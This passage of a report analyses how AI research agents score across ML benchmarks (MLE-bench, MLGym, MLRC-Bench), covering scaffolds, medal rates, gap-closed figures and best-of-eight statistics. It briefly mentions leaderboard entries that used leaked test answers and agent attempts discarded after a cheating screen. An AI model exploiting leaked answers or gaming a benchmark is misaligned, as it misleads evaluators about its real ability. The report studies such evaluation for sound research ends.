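# How AI agents' success varies across types of machine learning research problem

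## Agents, benchmarks and what counts as success

Machine learning research often means improving a working program's score on a measured task, such as labelling photographs or forecasting rain. Because the result is a number, anyone can compare a person's attempt at a problem with an AI system's attempt at the same problem. Several research groups have therefore built benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems that AI agents attempt without human help. Each problem has its own data, rules and scoring program.

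AI agents' results differ widely across machine learning research problems. In *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), one agent closed 43% of the gap between the supplied starter code and the best human entry on a rainfall problem, but scored slightly below the starter code on an image problem. Agents have become much stronger since then, but their results are still uneven. Explaining why requires defining some terms and looking closely at how the benchmarks are scored.

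### What an agent does during a run

An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself over many steps, writing and running code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds in its glossary that an agent makes plans, adapts when outcomes are uncertain and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight.

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To do anything else, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a search procedure. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as mediating between the model and its environment and structuring the model's reasoning and planning. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes, sends back the output, and determines how much of the earlier work stays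 in the model's input.

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. In *MLE-BENCH*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o with three scaffolds. AIDE, which was built for data science competitions, searches through a tree of candidate programs and keeps prompting the model for improvements until time runs out. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds. They let the model choose tools as it goes and end the run early, which it sometimes did within minutes. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE and in 0.8% with MLAB. A benchmark score therefore measures the combination of model and scaffold. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in MLAB because AIDE is designed for single-file solutions and their tasks involve whole code repositories, so the agents' low scores may partly reflect the scaffold.

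A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to final submission. One task in the *MLGym* benchmark (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The agent starts with a description of the task, a list of commands it can use and a baseline, which is the working solution supplied with a task for the agent to beat. The baseline for this task labels 49.71% of the images correctly.

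The model writes a short piece of reasoning and one command, such as one to open the baseline's training script. The scaffold executes the command and returns the file's text. Next the model might edit the script, adding layers to the network or changing how fast it learns, and then start a training job. The job may return a log of steadily falling error, or a crash message that the model has to resolve. When there is something to score, the command "validate" returns a result, and the cycle of editing, training and scoring begins again. The command "submit" ends the run. If the agent has not submitted after 50 steps, the software stops it and submits the code as it is.

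A step may involve viewing a file or running an entire training job, so Nathani and colleagues cap training time separately. Their scaffold also shows the model only its five most recent exchanges, so a good configuration found at step 12 can be out of view by step 30. An agent can check its score without ending the run, so they record both the best result it obtained during the run and the one it submitted.

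The score an agent can see while it works also matters. Researchers normally tune their solutions using a development score and judge the result by a separate test score, which comes from held-out data. This guards against solutions that fit the quirks of the data used to tune them. MLRC-Bench enforces the separation, but MLGym's "validate" command reports performance on the test set itself, so an agent can tune directly to the score that decides its result. MLE-bench gives the agent no score during a run. Its checker only confirms that a submission has the right format, so an agent must hold back some of its training data and test itself on that to measure its progress.

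### Three benchmarks

MLE-bench, from OpenAI, is the largest of the three. Its problems come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions, removed those in Kaggle's less carefully vetted "community" category, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The problems range from spotting insults in online comments to detecting ink on ancient scrolls. Each has a clear statement, tidy data and one metric, and accepts as its answer a table of predictions in a CSV file. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real research often lacks a clear problem statement, and that working out the data and the metric is part of the research.

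The agent has 24 hours and receives the competition's description, the data and a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), but no starter code. It may not fill in predictions by hand or look up other people's solutions, and a plagiarism detector compares its code with 50 public notebooks from the same competition. A grading script then scores the predictions and works out where they would have placed on the competition's historical leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so for many competitions Chan and colleagues made a new test set, usually by setting aside a tenth of the public training data.

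The benchmark's code repository, *MLE-Bench*, lists several competitions in which errors in this preparation left the answers exposed in the files supplied to agents. In one, about people asking strangers online for a free pizza, a single data field reveals who got one. The maintainers have postponed repairs until a second version so that existing scores stay valid. The two highest entries on the leaderboard are marked to show that their makers reported using leaked answers.

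MLGym has 13 tasks and accepts a wider range of submissions. Three tasks are in vision, three in reinforcement learning, three in game theory, two in language and one in data science, and the last requires a faster solver for logic puzzles. Depending on the task, the agent submits predictions, a trained network, a learning algorithm or a file containing a game strategy. It can read the evaluation script but cannot change it. Every task comes with a baseline, and each model gets four runs of at most 50 steps. In the game theory tasks, the agent may also read its opponent's code, so those tasks measure how well it can exploit a known strategy rather than guess a hidden one.

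Nathani and colleagues set out six levels of research ability, from reproducing a paper (level 0) to pursuing a research agenda over years (level 5), and place MLGym at level 1, which they call "Baseline Improvement".

Zhang and colleagues built MLRC-Bench from seven competitions held at machine learning conferences and workshops between 2022 and 2024. They looked for problems that call for a new method and excluded any that a standard algorithm or a long search over settings would solve. They rewrote each competition's starter code into a common layout in which the agent can edit only the folder that holds the method. The agent cannot change the evaluation scripts or see the test data during development. The system saves a copy of the code after every change. When the run ends, it takes the copy with the best development score and evaluates it on the test data.

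Each run is limited to 50 steps and five hours, except on the rainfall task, which allows 100 steps and ten hours because its baseline is slow to train. Each solution also has a runtime limit: half an hour for most tasks, one hour for model merging, and three and a half hours for few-shot learning. If a few-shot solution used all of its time, the agent could complete only one experiment in the run.

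Zhang and colleagues run each agent eight times per task and report the best attempt. This generous rule makes their figures hard to compare with MLE-bench's, which are averages over runs. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview model won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight counted.

### The task families

A task family is a group of tasks that share a subject area or kind of data. These are the families in the three benchmarks:

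| Task family | What the agent has to achieve | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular prediction | Predict one column of a table from the others, such as the price of a house from its features. | MLE-bench, MLGym |
| Vision | Label, caption or outline what is in an image, or find where an action starts and ends in a video. | All three |
| Text | Classify or interpret written passages, for example by flagging abusive comments. | MLE-bench, MLGym |
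| Audio | Recognise sounds, such as the calls of birds or whales. | MLE-bench |
| Language-model efficiency | Get a better language model out of a limited amount of data and computing time. | MLGym, MLRC-Bench |
| Model merging (a branch of language-model efficiency) | Combine several specialised language models into one that handles many kinds of task. | MLRC-Bench |
| Reinforcement learning | Train a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, for instance to play an arcade game. | MLGym |
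| Games and logic | Write a strategy that beats a given opponent, or a rule that speeds up a puzzle solver. | MLGym |
| Few-shot learning | Build an image classifier that can pick up new categories from between one and 20 examples of each. | MLRC-Bench |
| Unlearning | Make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples, while keeping its accuracy on everything else. | MLRC-Bench |
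| Rainfall prediction | Turn satellite images into detailed maps of the rain that will fall over the next few hours. | MLRC-Bench |
| Recommendation | Rank the products a shopper is most likely to look at or buy next. | MLE-bench, MLRC-Bench |
| Backdoor recovery | Find the hidden phrases that make a tampered language model write malicious code. | MLRC-Bench |

MLE-bench includes many image classification competitions, but unlearning, few-shot learning and backdoor recovery are each tested by only one competition. If agents do badly at the unlearning task, it is impossible to tell from the benchmark alone whether they struggle with unlearning in general or with something peculiar to that competition.

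### Three yardsticks

MLE-bench's main metric is the medal rate, the share of Kaggle competitions in which the agent's score would have earned at least a bronze medal. The bronze threshold depends on how many teams entered: the top 40% with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 teams with 250 to 999, and the top 10% with 1,000 or more. An agent can therefore earn bronze in a small contest by beating 60% of the teams, which is well short of matching the winner.

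A medal also depends on rank, which may not reflect how far apart the scores are. The MLE-bench repository lists three competitions where the top score is very close to the median, so a tiny improvement can move an agent ahead of hundreds of teams. In other competitions, a large improvement may still fall short of bronze and so not count toward the medal rate.

The human entrants often had weeks or months, while the agent has 24 hours. On Kaggle, they could also typically make up to five submissions a day and see a score for each. The agent, however, has newer tools. One of the competitions, on detecting whale calls, dates from 2013, so its human entrants had only the methods of that year. In 2025 conference slides also titled *MLE-bench*, the benchmark's makers call comparisons with human baselines "not apples-to-apples".

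MLGym measures improvement over the baseline in each task's own units. To rank models across tasks, Nathani and colleagues compute for each task a ratio r between a model's score and the best score any model achieved, where 1 is best and larger values are worse. They then plot the share of tasks on which log₁₀(r) is below a threshold, across a range of thresholds, and take the area under that curve. A model that fails to beat the baseline on a task receives a score slightly worse than the baseline's. The area measures a model's performance relative to the other models in the comparison and uses no human results.

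MLRC-Bench reports the "gap closed", which is the agent's gain over the baseline as a percentage of the top human solution's gain. The top human solution is the best result by a human entrant or published method on the same task.

gap closed = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (top human score − baseline score) × 100

Suppose the baseline classifies 60% of images correctly and the winning human entry 80%. An agent that reaches 65% has closed 5 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 25. At 84% it would score 120, ahead of the best human, and at 55% it would score −25.

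Dividing by the human gain puts very different tasks on one scale, but it makes the figure sensitive to the size of that gain. If the best human had reached only 62%, the same drop to 55% would count as −250. One such failure can pull an agent's average below zero even if the agent did well on every other task. The figure also depends on how good the baseline is, since a poor one leaves room for gains that require no particular insight.

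Only the medal rate and the gap closed compare an agent with people, so "success" on MLGym is a weaker claim. An agent that raises accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 49.71% to 65% succeeds by MLGym's standard, although ordinary networks have exceeded 90% on those images for years. A medal depends on whether the agent clears a threshold in a whole field of human entrants, while the gap closed measures its distance from the single best human result.

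The quantity most worth predicting is where an agent's result will fall between the baseline and the best human result. Some possible predictors are visible before the agent starts, including how many hours a skilled person would need, the subject area, how good the baseline is, and whether there is a known solution (a published method or common recipe that already does well on the problem or a similar one). Others concern the work itself, such as conflicting objectives or experiments that take hours each.

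## How close agents come to the best human on seven research competitions

Zhang and colleagues tested five language models on the seven competitions in MLRC-Bench: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Google's gemini-exp-1206, an experimental version of Gemini. The companies released these models between July 2024 and January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

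Each model worked alone in the MLAB scaffold. In two further configurations, GPT-4o also received an idea to work from. In one, the ideas came from research papers and the reports of top competitors. In the other, they came from CoI-Agent, a program that uses OpenAI's o1 model to arrange published papers into chains and propose what might come next.

The figures below are percentages of the gap between the baseline (0) and the top human solution (100) that the agent closed. Each is the best of eight runs.

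| Configuration | Rainfall | Backdoor recovery | Unlearning | Model merging | Product recommendation | Action localisation | Few-shot learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 43.1 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o with CoI-Agent idea | 39.4 | 4.0 | 11.8 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −4.9 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.5 | 11.5 | 6.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −4.9 | 6.3 |
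| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 10.4 | −18.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −4.9 | 5.4 |
| o3-mini | 25.1 | 6.2 | 3.6 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −4.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o with human idea | 12.3 | 8.8 | 6.8 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −4.9 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 14.6 | 39.9 | −94.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | −4.9 | −5.2 |

No configuration closed half the gap on any task. Each of the 49 results is the best of eight attempts, yet 14 are below the baseline. Another 18 are between 0 and 5, including the two merging results that are printed as 5.0 but are slightly below 5 before rounding. The remaining 17 are above 5: seven in rainfall prediction, six in backdoor recovery and four in unlearning.

 

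### Results by task

Rainfall prediction is the only task on which every configuration made a large gain, with gains ranging from 12.3 to 47.5. Solutions are scored by the critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts of rain divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. GPT-4o roughly doubled the baseline's score, while the top human solution more than tripled it. Zhang and colleagues think agents did well here because similar solutions are easy to find online.

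In backdoor recovery, a defensive exercise, every configuration beat the baseline, which was close to random guessing. Claude scored 39.9, about three times the next-best result, and the other six configurations scored between 4.0 and 12.9. Claude's solution was slower and more complicated than the baseline.

Success on one of these tasks did not carry over to the other. Of the five models working alone, Claude was the best at backdoor recovery and the worst at rainfall prediction, while GPT-4o was the best at rainfall prediction and fourth at backdoor recovery.

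Scores vary most on unlearning. Five configurations made gains of 3.6 to 11.8, the highest from GPT-4o using an idea from CoI-Agent. Working alone, GPT-4o scored −18.0, and Claude scored −94.7 with a method that treated forgetting and preserving accuracy as separate stages.

On the other four tasks, agents stayed within about five points of the baseline. The raw scores make clear how little they achieved:

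| Task | Best agent's change from the baseline score | Top human's change from the baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | +100.8% | +212.0% |
| Backdoor recovery | +247.9% | +621.3% |
| Unlearning | +7.3% | +61.9% |
| Model merging | +3.4% | +68.2% |
| Product recommendation | +12.3% | +412.6% |
| Action localisation | +2.2% | +284.6% |
| Few-shot learning | −3.2% | +304.5% |

In action localisation (marking where actions start and end in a video), the top human solution scored almost four times as high as the baseline, while the best agent improved on the baseline by about 2%. In product recommendation, Claude improved on the baseline by 12.3%, but the top human solution scored five times as high as the baseline.

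The room for improvement on a task does not explain how well agents did on it. Humans made their largest relative gain on backdoor recovery, where agents also did well, and their next largest on product recommendation, where agents achieved almost nothing. Model merging and unlearning had the smallest human gains, and agents did not do especially well on either.

Coding errors don't explain the results well either. Zhang and colleagues examined all 56 of Gemini's runs and found relatively few errors in few-shot learning. They found more in rainfall prediction, often because Gemini gave a command the wrong arguments or referred to files that did not exist. Yet Gemini closed 43.1% of the gap on rainfall prediction and fell below the baseline on few-shot learning. An agent may make few errors just because it tries very little.

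Errors probably did hold agents back overall. Gemini fixed only 17.2% of the errors it encountered, according to labels that another language model assigned. Gemini also spent few steps on ideas before writing code, and often hurried to submit near the end. Newer agents may have fewer of these problems, which is another reason to treat the scores as historical.

### How one task can change an average

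Gemini has the highest average, 9.3, but rainfall prediction supplies 43.1 of the 65.1 points in its total. Without rainfall, its average over the other six tasks is 3.7. Gemini's median result across all seven tasks is 5.0, so it typically closes about a twentieth of the gap rather than a tenth. The medians of the other configurations run from 0.3 to 3.0.

Claude's average is misleading in the opposite direction, because one task, unlearning, pulls it down. Its seven results add up to −36.3, which gives the −5.2 in the table. Without unlearning, the total is 58.4 and the average is 9.7, almost level with Gemini's 9.9 on the same six tasks. The next table repeats the calculation for every configuration.

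| Configuration | All seven tasks | Without rainfall | Without unlearning | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9.3 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o with CoI-Agent idea | 7.1 | 1.7 | 6.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | −1.6 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| o3-mini | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with human idea | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −5.2 | −8.5 | 9.7 | 8.8 |

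Claude goes from last place to a clear first when both tasks are left out. That lead also depends on a single task, since backdoor recovery accounts for 39.9 of its remaining 43.8 points. These changes show that seven tasks are too few for the averages to rank these models reliably, though dropping tasks after seeing the scores is not a valid way to find the best model.

Part of the problem is that the same failure lowers the gap closed more where the human gain was small. If an agent's score fell to zero on backdoor recovery, where the top human gained 621.3% over the baseline, its gap closed would be −100 ÷ 621.3 × 100, or about −16. On unlearning, where the human gain was only 61.9%, it would be about −162. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark sets the unlearning baseline at 0.061 and the top human score at 0.098, so Claude's gap closed of −94.7 corresponds to a score of about 0.025.

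Averaging the raw percentage changes instead reverses the order. Claude ranks first, with an average improvement of 31.9% over the baseline, and Gemini second, with 25.0%. This average is also distorted, because Claude's 247.9% gain on backdoor recovery outweighs all its other results. The results for individual tasks are much more informative than either average.

### What the best of eight runs can and cannot tell

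Within a run, the system selects the agent's code by its development score, so luck on the test data cannot influence the choice. But the reported result is the best of eight test scores, which makes it partly dependent on that luck.

An agent that submits eight methods and reports the best result can show a gain even if every method is exactly as good as the baseline. If random variation in the measured results is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points of gap closed, the highest of the eight will on average be about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 2.8 points. Gains of 0.3 to 0.8 on action localisation could easily be noise of this kind.

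The negative results are worse than they look because each is a configuration's best reported result. No valid run of the configuration that scored −4.9 on few-shot learning did better, and one unlucky run cannot explain Claude's −94.7 on unlearning.

The best score also says nothing about reliability. Zhang and colleagues address this by calling a run successful if it closes at least 5% of the gap, then estimating the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds. If c of n runs succeeded, the standard estimate for k runs is:

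chance of at least one success = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in one of eight runs has a 12.5% chance of at least one success in a single run, 50% in four and 100% in all eight. For an agent that succeeds in four of eight, the chance is 50% in a single run and 98.6% in four. Both agents would count as successful in a best-of-eight table, although the second succeeded four times as often.

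The results by task put limits on these chances:

- **Rainfall prediction:** all seven configurations succeeded at least once in eight runs.
- **Backdoor recovery:** six of the seven did. The exception was GPT-4o with an idea from CoI-Agent, at 4.0.
- **Unlearning:** four did. Zhang and colleagues' commentary mentions successes only on rainfall and backdoor recovery, but their own grades include these four.
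- **Model merging, product recommendation, action localisation and few-shot learning:** none did, so the estimated chance stays at zero from one run to eight.

Eight failures are weak evidence about a single configuration, because an agent with a 31% chance of success per run would still fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. But the seven configurations together made 56 runs at each task. If they all had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 5% or lower for 56 failures to be at least that likely. Model merging is a borderline case, since Gemini and Claude both came within a rounding error of the threshold.

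Zhang and colleagues found that more runs helped across the tasks combined, but with diminishing returns. The chance of success was about the same whether agents used eight runs to try one idea eight times, two ideas four times each, or four ideas twice each. As the agents refined a solution within a run, GPT-4o and Claude gradually raised their development scores, while the other models levelled off after a few changes. Their programs kept getting longer and slower anyway.

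### Later results on the same tasks

Newer models appear to have no published scores on these seven tasks. In August 2025, the score files behind Zhang and colleagues' public leaderboard had not changed for about three months. The NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper still lists Gemini's 9.3% as the best average.

In June 2026, a Stanford archive of benchmark results still listed only seven agents for Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The archive uses codes instead of names, but these are almost certainly the original seven configurations, because each agent's average matches the midpoint between one configuration's average gap closed and its average raw improvement. For example, Gemini's 9.3% and 25.0% give the archive's top figure of 17.1%. Claude ranks second on this combined score, although it is last on one of the two measures and first on the other.

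The one later test used an old model. A developer rebuilt Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for Inspect, the UK government's open-source software for testing AI models, and ran GPT-4o again:

| Task | Original GPT-4o result | Later GPT-4o result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor recovery | 10.4 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | −18.0 | −3.4 |
| Model merging | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Product recommendation | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Action localisation | 0.3 | −0.8 |
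| Few-shot learning | −4.9 | −2.9 |
| Rainfall prediction | 47.5 | Not run |

Scores on the four tasks where agents had achieved little changed by two points or less. The gain on backdoor recovery disappeared, and the loss on unlearning became much smaller. These two changes nearly canceled out, so GPT-4o's average over the six tasks went only from −1.6 to about −1.

The developer found that GPT-4o often failed to get a test score. When it did get one, the score was frequently the baseline's, because the agent had run the baseline last. The developer suggests that some of the original successes may have been chance results from one run out of eight.

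The rebuilt benchmark tests the last method the agent ran, whereas the original tests the one with the best development score. The developer thinks this makes little difference, since agents usually submit their first approach straight away. The rebuilt version also uses a newer model to edit code. The developer does not say how many runs are behind each result. The failure to repeat the backdoor gain is therefore a reason to be cautious about the original figure, but it does not refute it.

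The developer left rainfall prediction out of the rebuilt benchmark because its dataset was unavailable, so the rebuild could not check GPT-4o's score of 47.5 on that task, the highest any agent achieved across the seven tasks.

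## Human hours as a measure of difficulty in Kaggle competitions

Seven tasks are too few to show which features of a problem make it hard for agents. MLE-bench has 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues rated the complexity of each by estimating how long an experienced machine learning engineer would need to produce a "sensible solution", excluding model training time. They labelled 22 competitions low complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours).

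The labels are estimates, since Chan and colleagues did not time engineers at work. A sensible solution may also fall well short of a medal, because a competition can take months to win even when a sensible solution is quick to build. Even so, if human hours are a good guide to what agents find hard, medal rates should fall from low to medium and from medium to high.

### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

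The first seven rows below come from the benchmark's official leaderboard. The last three come from two papers published in August 2026: *ScienceFlow*, by a team at Huawei, and *Praxist*, by Li, Murtadha and colleagues, who also tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. All figures are medal rates in percent.

| Agent and model | Date | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o | October 2024 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
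| AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | May 2025 | 48.2 | 9.0 | 18.7 | 22.4 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | June 2025 | 48.5 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 29.3 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | September 2025 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| Leeroo, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 68.2 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
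| ScienceFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | August 2026 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Praxist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August 2026 | 90.9 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

Every agent in the table did best on low-complexity competitions, but the size of the advantage has changed. In October 2024, AIDE with o1-preview won medals about four times as often in low-complexity competitions as in medium-complexity ones. By August 2026, the gap between ScienceFlow's medal rates in the two groups was under six percentage points.

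The main gap is now between high-complexity competitions and the rest. From Leeroo in December 2025 to ScienceFlow in August 2026, the success rate rose by 30 points on medium-complexity competitions but by only 4.4 points on high-complexity ones, which is less than one competition out of 15. Agents now begin to fail often at about ten hours of human work, up from about two.

The 2026 agents had unequal resources. ScienceFlow used up to two GPUs, while the benchmark's standard machine has one. Its makers estimate that it would have won medals in 63.6% of competitions with a single GPU, slightly below the 65.3% that MLEvolve later reached with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Code could run up to eight experiments at once and made only one pass through the benchmark. Five competitions had no accepted score after a screen for cheating and count as failures. Still, both agents show the same small gap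 between low and medium difficulty.

Praxist's figures are not comparable with the rest because, for each competition, Li, Murtadha and colleagues report the attempt with the highest official score among those that passed an integrity check. Kaggle entrants cannot choose their final entry by its score on the hidden test data.

Praxist earned one of its high-complexity golds for predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. It scored an AUROC of 0.659, where guessing averages 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The benchmark's test set holds about a tenth of 585 cases. If 59 cases were split evenly between the two classes, roughly one random guesser in 55 would do at least as well. Picking the best of several dozen attempts could therefore produce such a score without any skill.

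How much does the complexity label help in predicting whether an attempt will win a medal? Without the label, the best guess is whichever outcome was more common overall. With it, the guess can differ by level:

| Agent | Correct without the label | Correct with the label |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 83% | 83% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 65% | 76% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 64% |
| ScienceFlow | 70% | 72% |

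The label was most useful in 2025, when a good agent usually won a medal in competitions labelled low and usually failed to in the others. In 2024, "no medal" was the best guess at every level. By 2026, knowing the label changed the best guess only for the 15 competitions labelled high, where the odds were close to even. These percentages slightly overstate how useful the label is, because the guesses were chosen and tested on the same results.

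### Why some agents did worse on medium than on high

Eight of the 26 entries on the February 2026 leaderboard have a lower medal rate on medium than on high. The latest dates from November 2025. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists another case, a single run of AIDE with DeepSeek-R1 that scored 7.9% on medium and 13.3% on high. This should not happen if human hours alone determine how difficult a competition is for an agent.

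One possible explanation is that the medal thresholds depend on the number of teams. Silver and gold vary with it much as bronze does:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |

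If the high-complexity competitions drew fewer teams, their medals would be easier to win. The medal rule can make a large difference. *MLE-World* (2026), a study of predicting the outcomes of machine learning experiments, gives the number of teams for several low-complexity competitions. One on converting written Russian into its spoken form had 163 teams, and a monthly tabular contest had 1,152. An entry that beat 70% of the teams would win bronze in the Russian contest and no medal in the tabular one.

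Agents do not always win medals in contests with few teams, though. The agents in *MLE-World* won no medals in 18 attempts at the Russian contest, but they won four golds in 18 attempts at another tabular contest, which had 1,189 teams.

The mix of medals is also evidence against the bronze threshold as the main cause. When Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview, 9.4% of attempts won gold, 4.1% silver and 3.4% bronze, so most of its medals were well above the bronze threshold. But gold is also easier to win in a small field, since it requires finishing in the top 10% when there are 100 teams and in the top 1.2% when there are 1,000.

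A fairer test uses the same threshold for every competition, such as beating the median human entry. *MARS* (2026) reports that ML-Master did this in 74.2% of its attempts at low-complexity competitions. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 44.9% over all 75 competitions, which implies about 33% for medium and high complexity combined. For R&D-Agent with GPT-5, the same calculation gives 74% on low and 26% on the rest. The medal rule therefore does not explain the agents' advantage on low-complexity competitions. These figures do not separate medium from high, so they cannot show whether field size caused the reversal between those two.

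Chance differences between a few competitions may be enough to explain why agents won medals at a higher rate on high competitions than on medium ones. There are only 15 high competitions, so each medal changes the rate by 6.7 percentage points. AIDE with o1-preview averaged 1.75 medals on them and would have averaged 1.27 at its medium rate, a difference of about half a medal. The difference is no larger than one and a half medals in any of the eight leaderboard entries. If two of the 15 competitions happened to suit agents, that could produce most of these reversals. Later results also fit this explanation, because agents went on to win medals in most of the medium competitions while their progress on the high ones slowed.

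### What else differs between the levels

Low-complexity competitions tend to be old; by the dates in *ScienceFlow*, 17 of the 22 are from 2019 or earlier. Chan and colleagues estimated how many hours an engineer would need with today's tools, but the original entrants set the scores needed for a medal. An old competition can therefore be both quick for a modern engineer and easy to win a medal in.

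In the 2013 whale-call contest, the agent built by Du and colleagues planned to pass the recordings through a neural network already trained on music, which the original entrants didn't have, and then fit a simple classifier to the output. ScienceFlow reached its first medal there in about seven minutes. Newer tools are a more likely reason for such results than familiarity with old competitions, at least for GPT-4o, which did no better on the ones it was more familiar with.

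Chan and colleagues also found that their agents struggled on competitions held after 2022. In this benchmark, a competition's age and the human hours it requires are so closely correlated that the medal rates by level cannot separate their effects.

Competitions labeled Low also have less data. They make up 29% of the benchmark's competitions but only about 5% of its data (158 GB of 3.3 TB). The labels exclude training time, but an agent with a 24-hour limit has to fit training within that time.

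ScienceFlow's timings suggest the time limit matters. Across the 18 low-difficulty competitions where it won at least one medal, the median time to the first medal was about an hour and a half. For 22 of the medium-difficulty competitions where it won medals, the median was about six and a half hours. Three of those 22 took more than 22 hours, including one with over seven million product photographs. Medium competitions still take the agent longer, even though it wins medals in most of them, so a shorter limit would widen the gap between the two groups again. Some of the extra time is spent on training, which the human estimates leave out.

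Agents also fail to make a valid submission more often in harder competitions. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 made a valid submission in 77% of its attempts at low-complexity competitions, and its overall rate of 53% implies only about 43% on the others. The medal rate treats a missing or badly formatted file the same as a poor model, so part of the effect of human hours came from invalid submissions. ML-Master made valid submissions in all its low-complexity attempts and about 91% of the rest, but its medal rate still fell by more than half.

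### Results by type of data

Chan and colleagues also sorted the competitions by the kind of data and the task. These are the 2024 medal rates in percent for AIDE with two models, on some of the categories:

| Category | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 18.8 | 18.9 |
| Image classification | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| Image segmentation (outlining objects) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Object detection | 0.0 | 0.0 |
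| Text classification | 1.2 | 11.7 |
| Audio classification | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| Signal processing | 29.9 | 42.9 |

The stronger model doubled the rate on image classification and raised it about tenfold on text classification. It made no difference on tabular competitions, where Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored between 17% and 20%.

Human hours explain some of the pattern. None of the segmentation or object detection competitions is low complexity, so their zero medal rates may reflect long tasks rather than a particular difficulty with outlining or finding objects. Signal processing has no low-complexity competitions either, yet o1-preview won medals in 42.9% of attempts. The standard error implies about 35 attempts in that category, or roughly two competitions, which is too few to conclude that agents are good at signal processing in general.

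A comparison within the low level removes most of the difference in hours. There, ScienceFlow won at least one medal in three runs on:

- all six text competitions
- both audio competitions
- eight of the ten image competitions
- two of the four tabular competitions.

*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that reuses skills from earlier competitions. The agent won gold on the same two tabular competitions as ScienceFlow and failed on the same two. Agents at this level now do worst on tabular data, although the weaker models of 2024 did comparatively well on it. This result is based on only four tabular competitions.

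The choice of model matters more for some data types than for others. Du and colleagues ran three models in the same scaffold on ten low-complexity competitions. On text, the models performed almost equally, scoring between 0.939 and 0.947 at detecting insults. The worst model's error was more than twice the best model's on cleaning up scanned documents, and about a third higher on predicting taxi fares.

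Agents have since won medals in some of the categories where they won none in 2024. ScienceFlow won a medal for forecasting the course of a lung disease, and Praxist's selected attempts include a silver for outlining the stomach and intestines in medical scans.

### Tabular competitions and crowded leaderboards

In the four tabular competitions in the low category, entrants predict things such as New York taxi fares and the properties of transparent materials that conduct electricity. They clean the data, compute new columns that might help, fit several models and blend the models' predictions.

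Li, Wu and colleagues let an agent add columns to the data in a credit card competition outside MLE-bench, while keeping the prediction model fixed. The new columns summarised each customer's history, such as recent trends and volatility. Over 53 rounds, the number of columns grew from 1,097 to 1,734 and the score rose from 0.7951 to 0.7981.

Gains this small can decide medals when many teams have almost the same score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) lists the human scores for two monthly tabular contests:

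| Contest | Median | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
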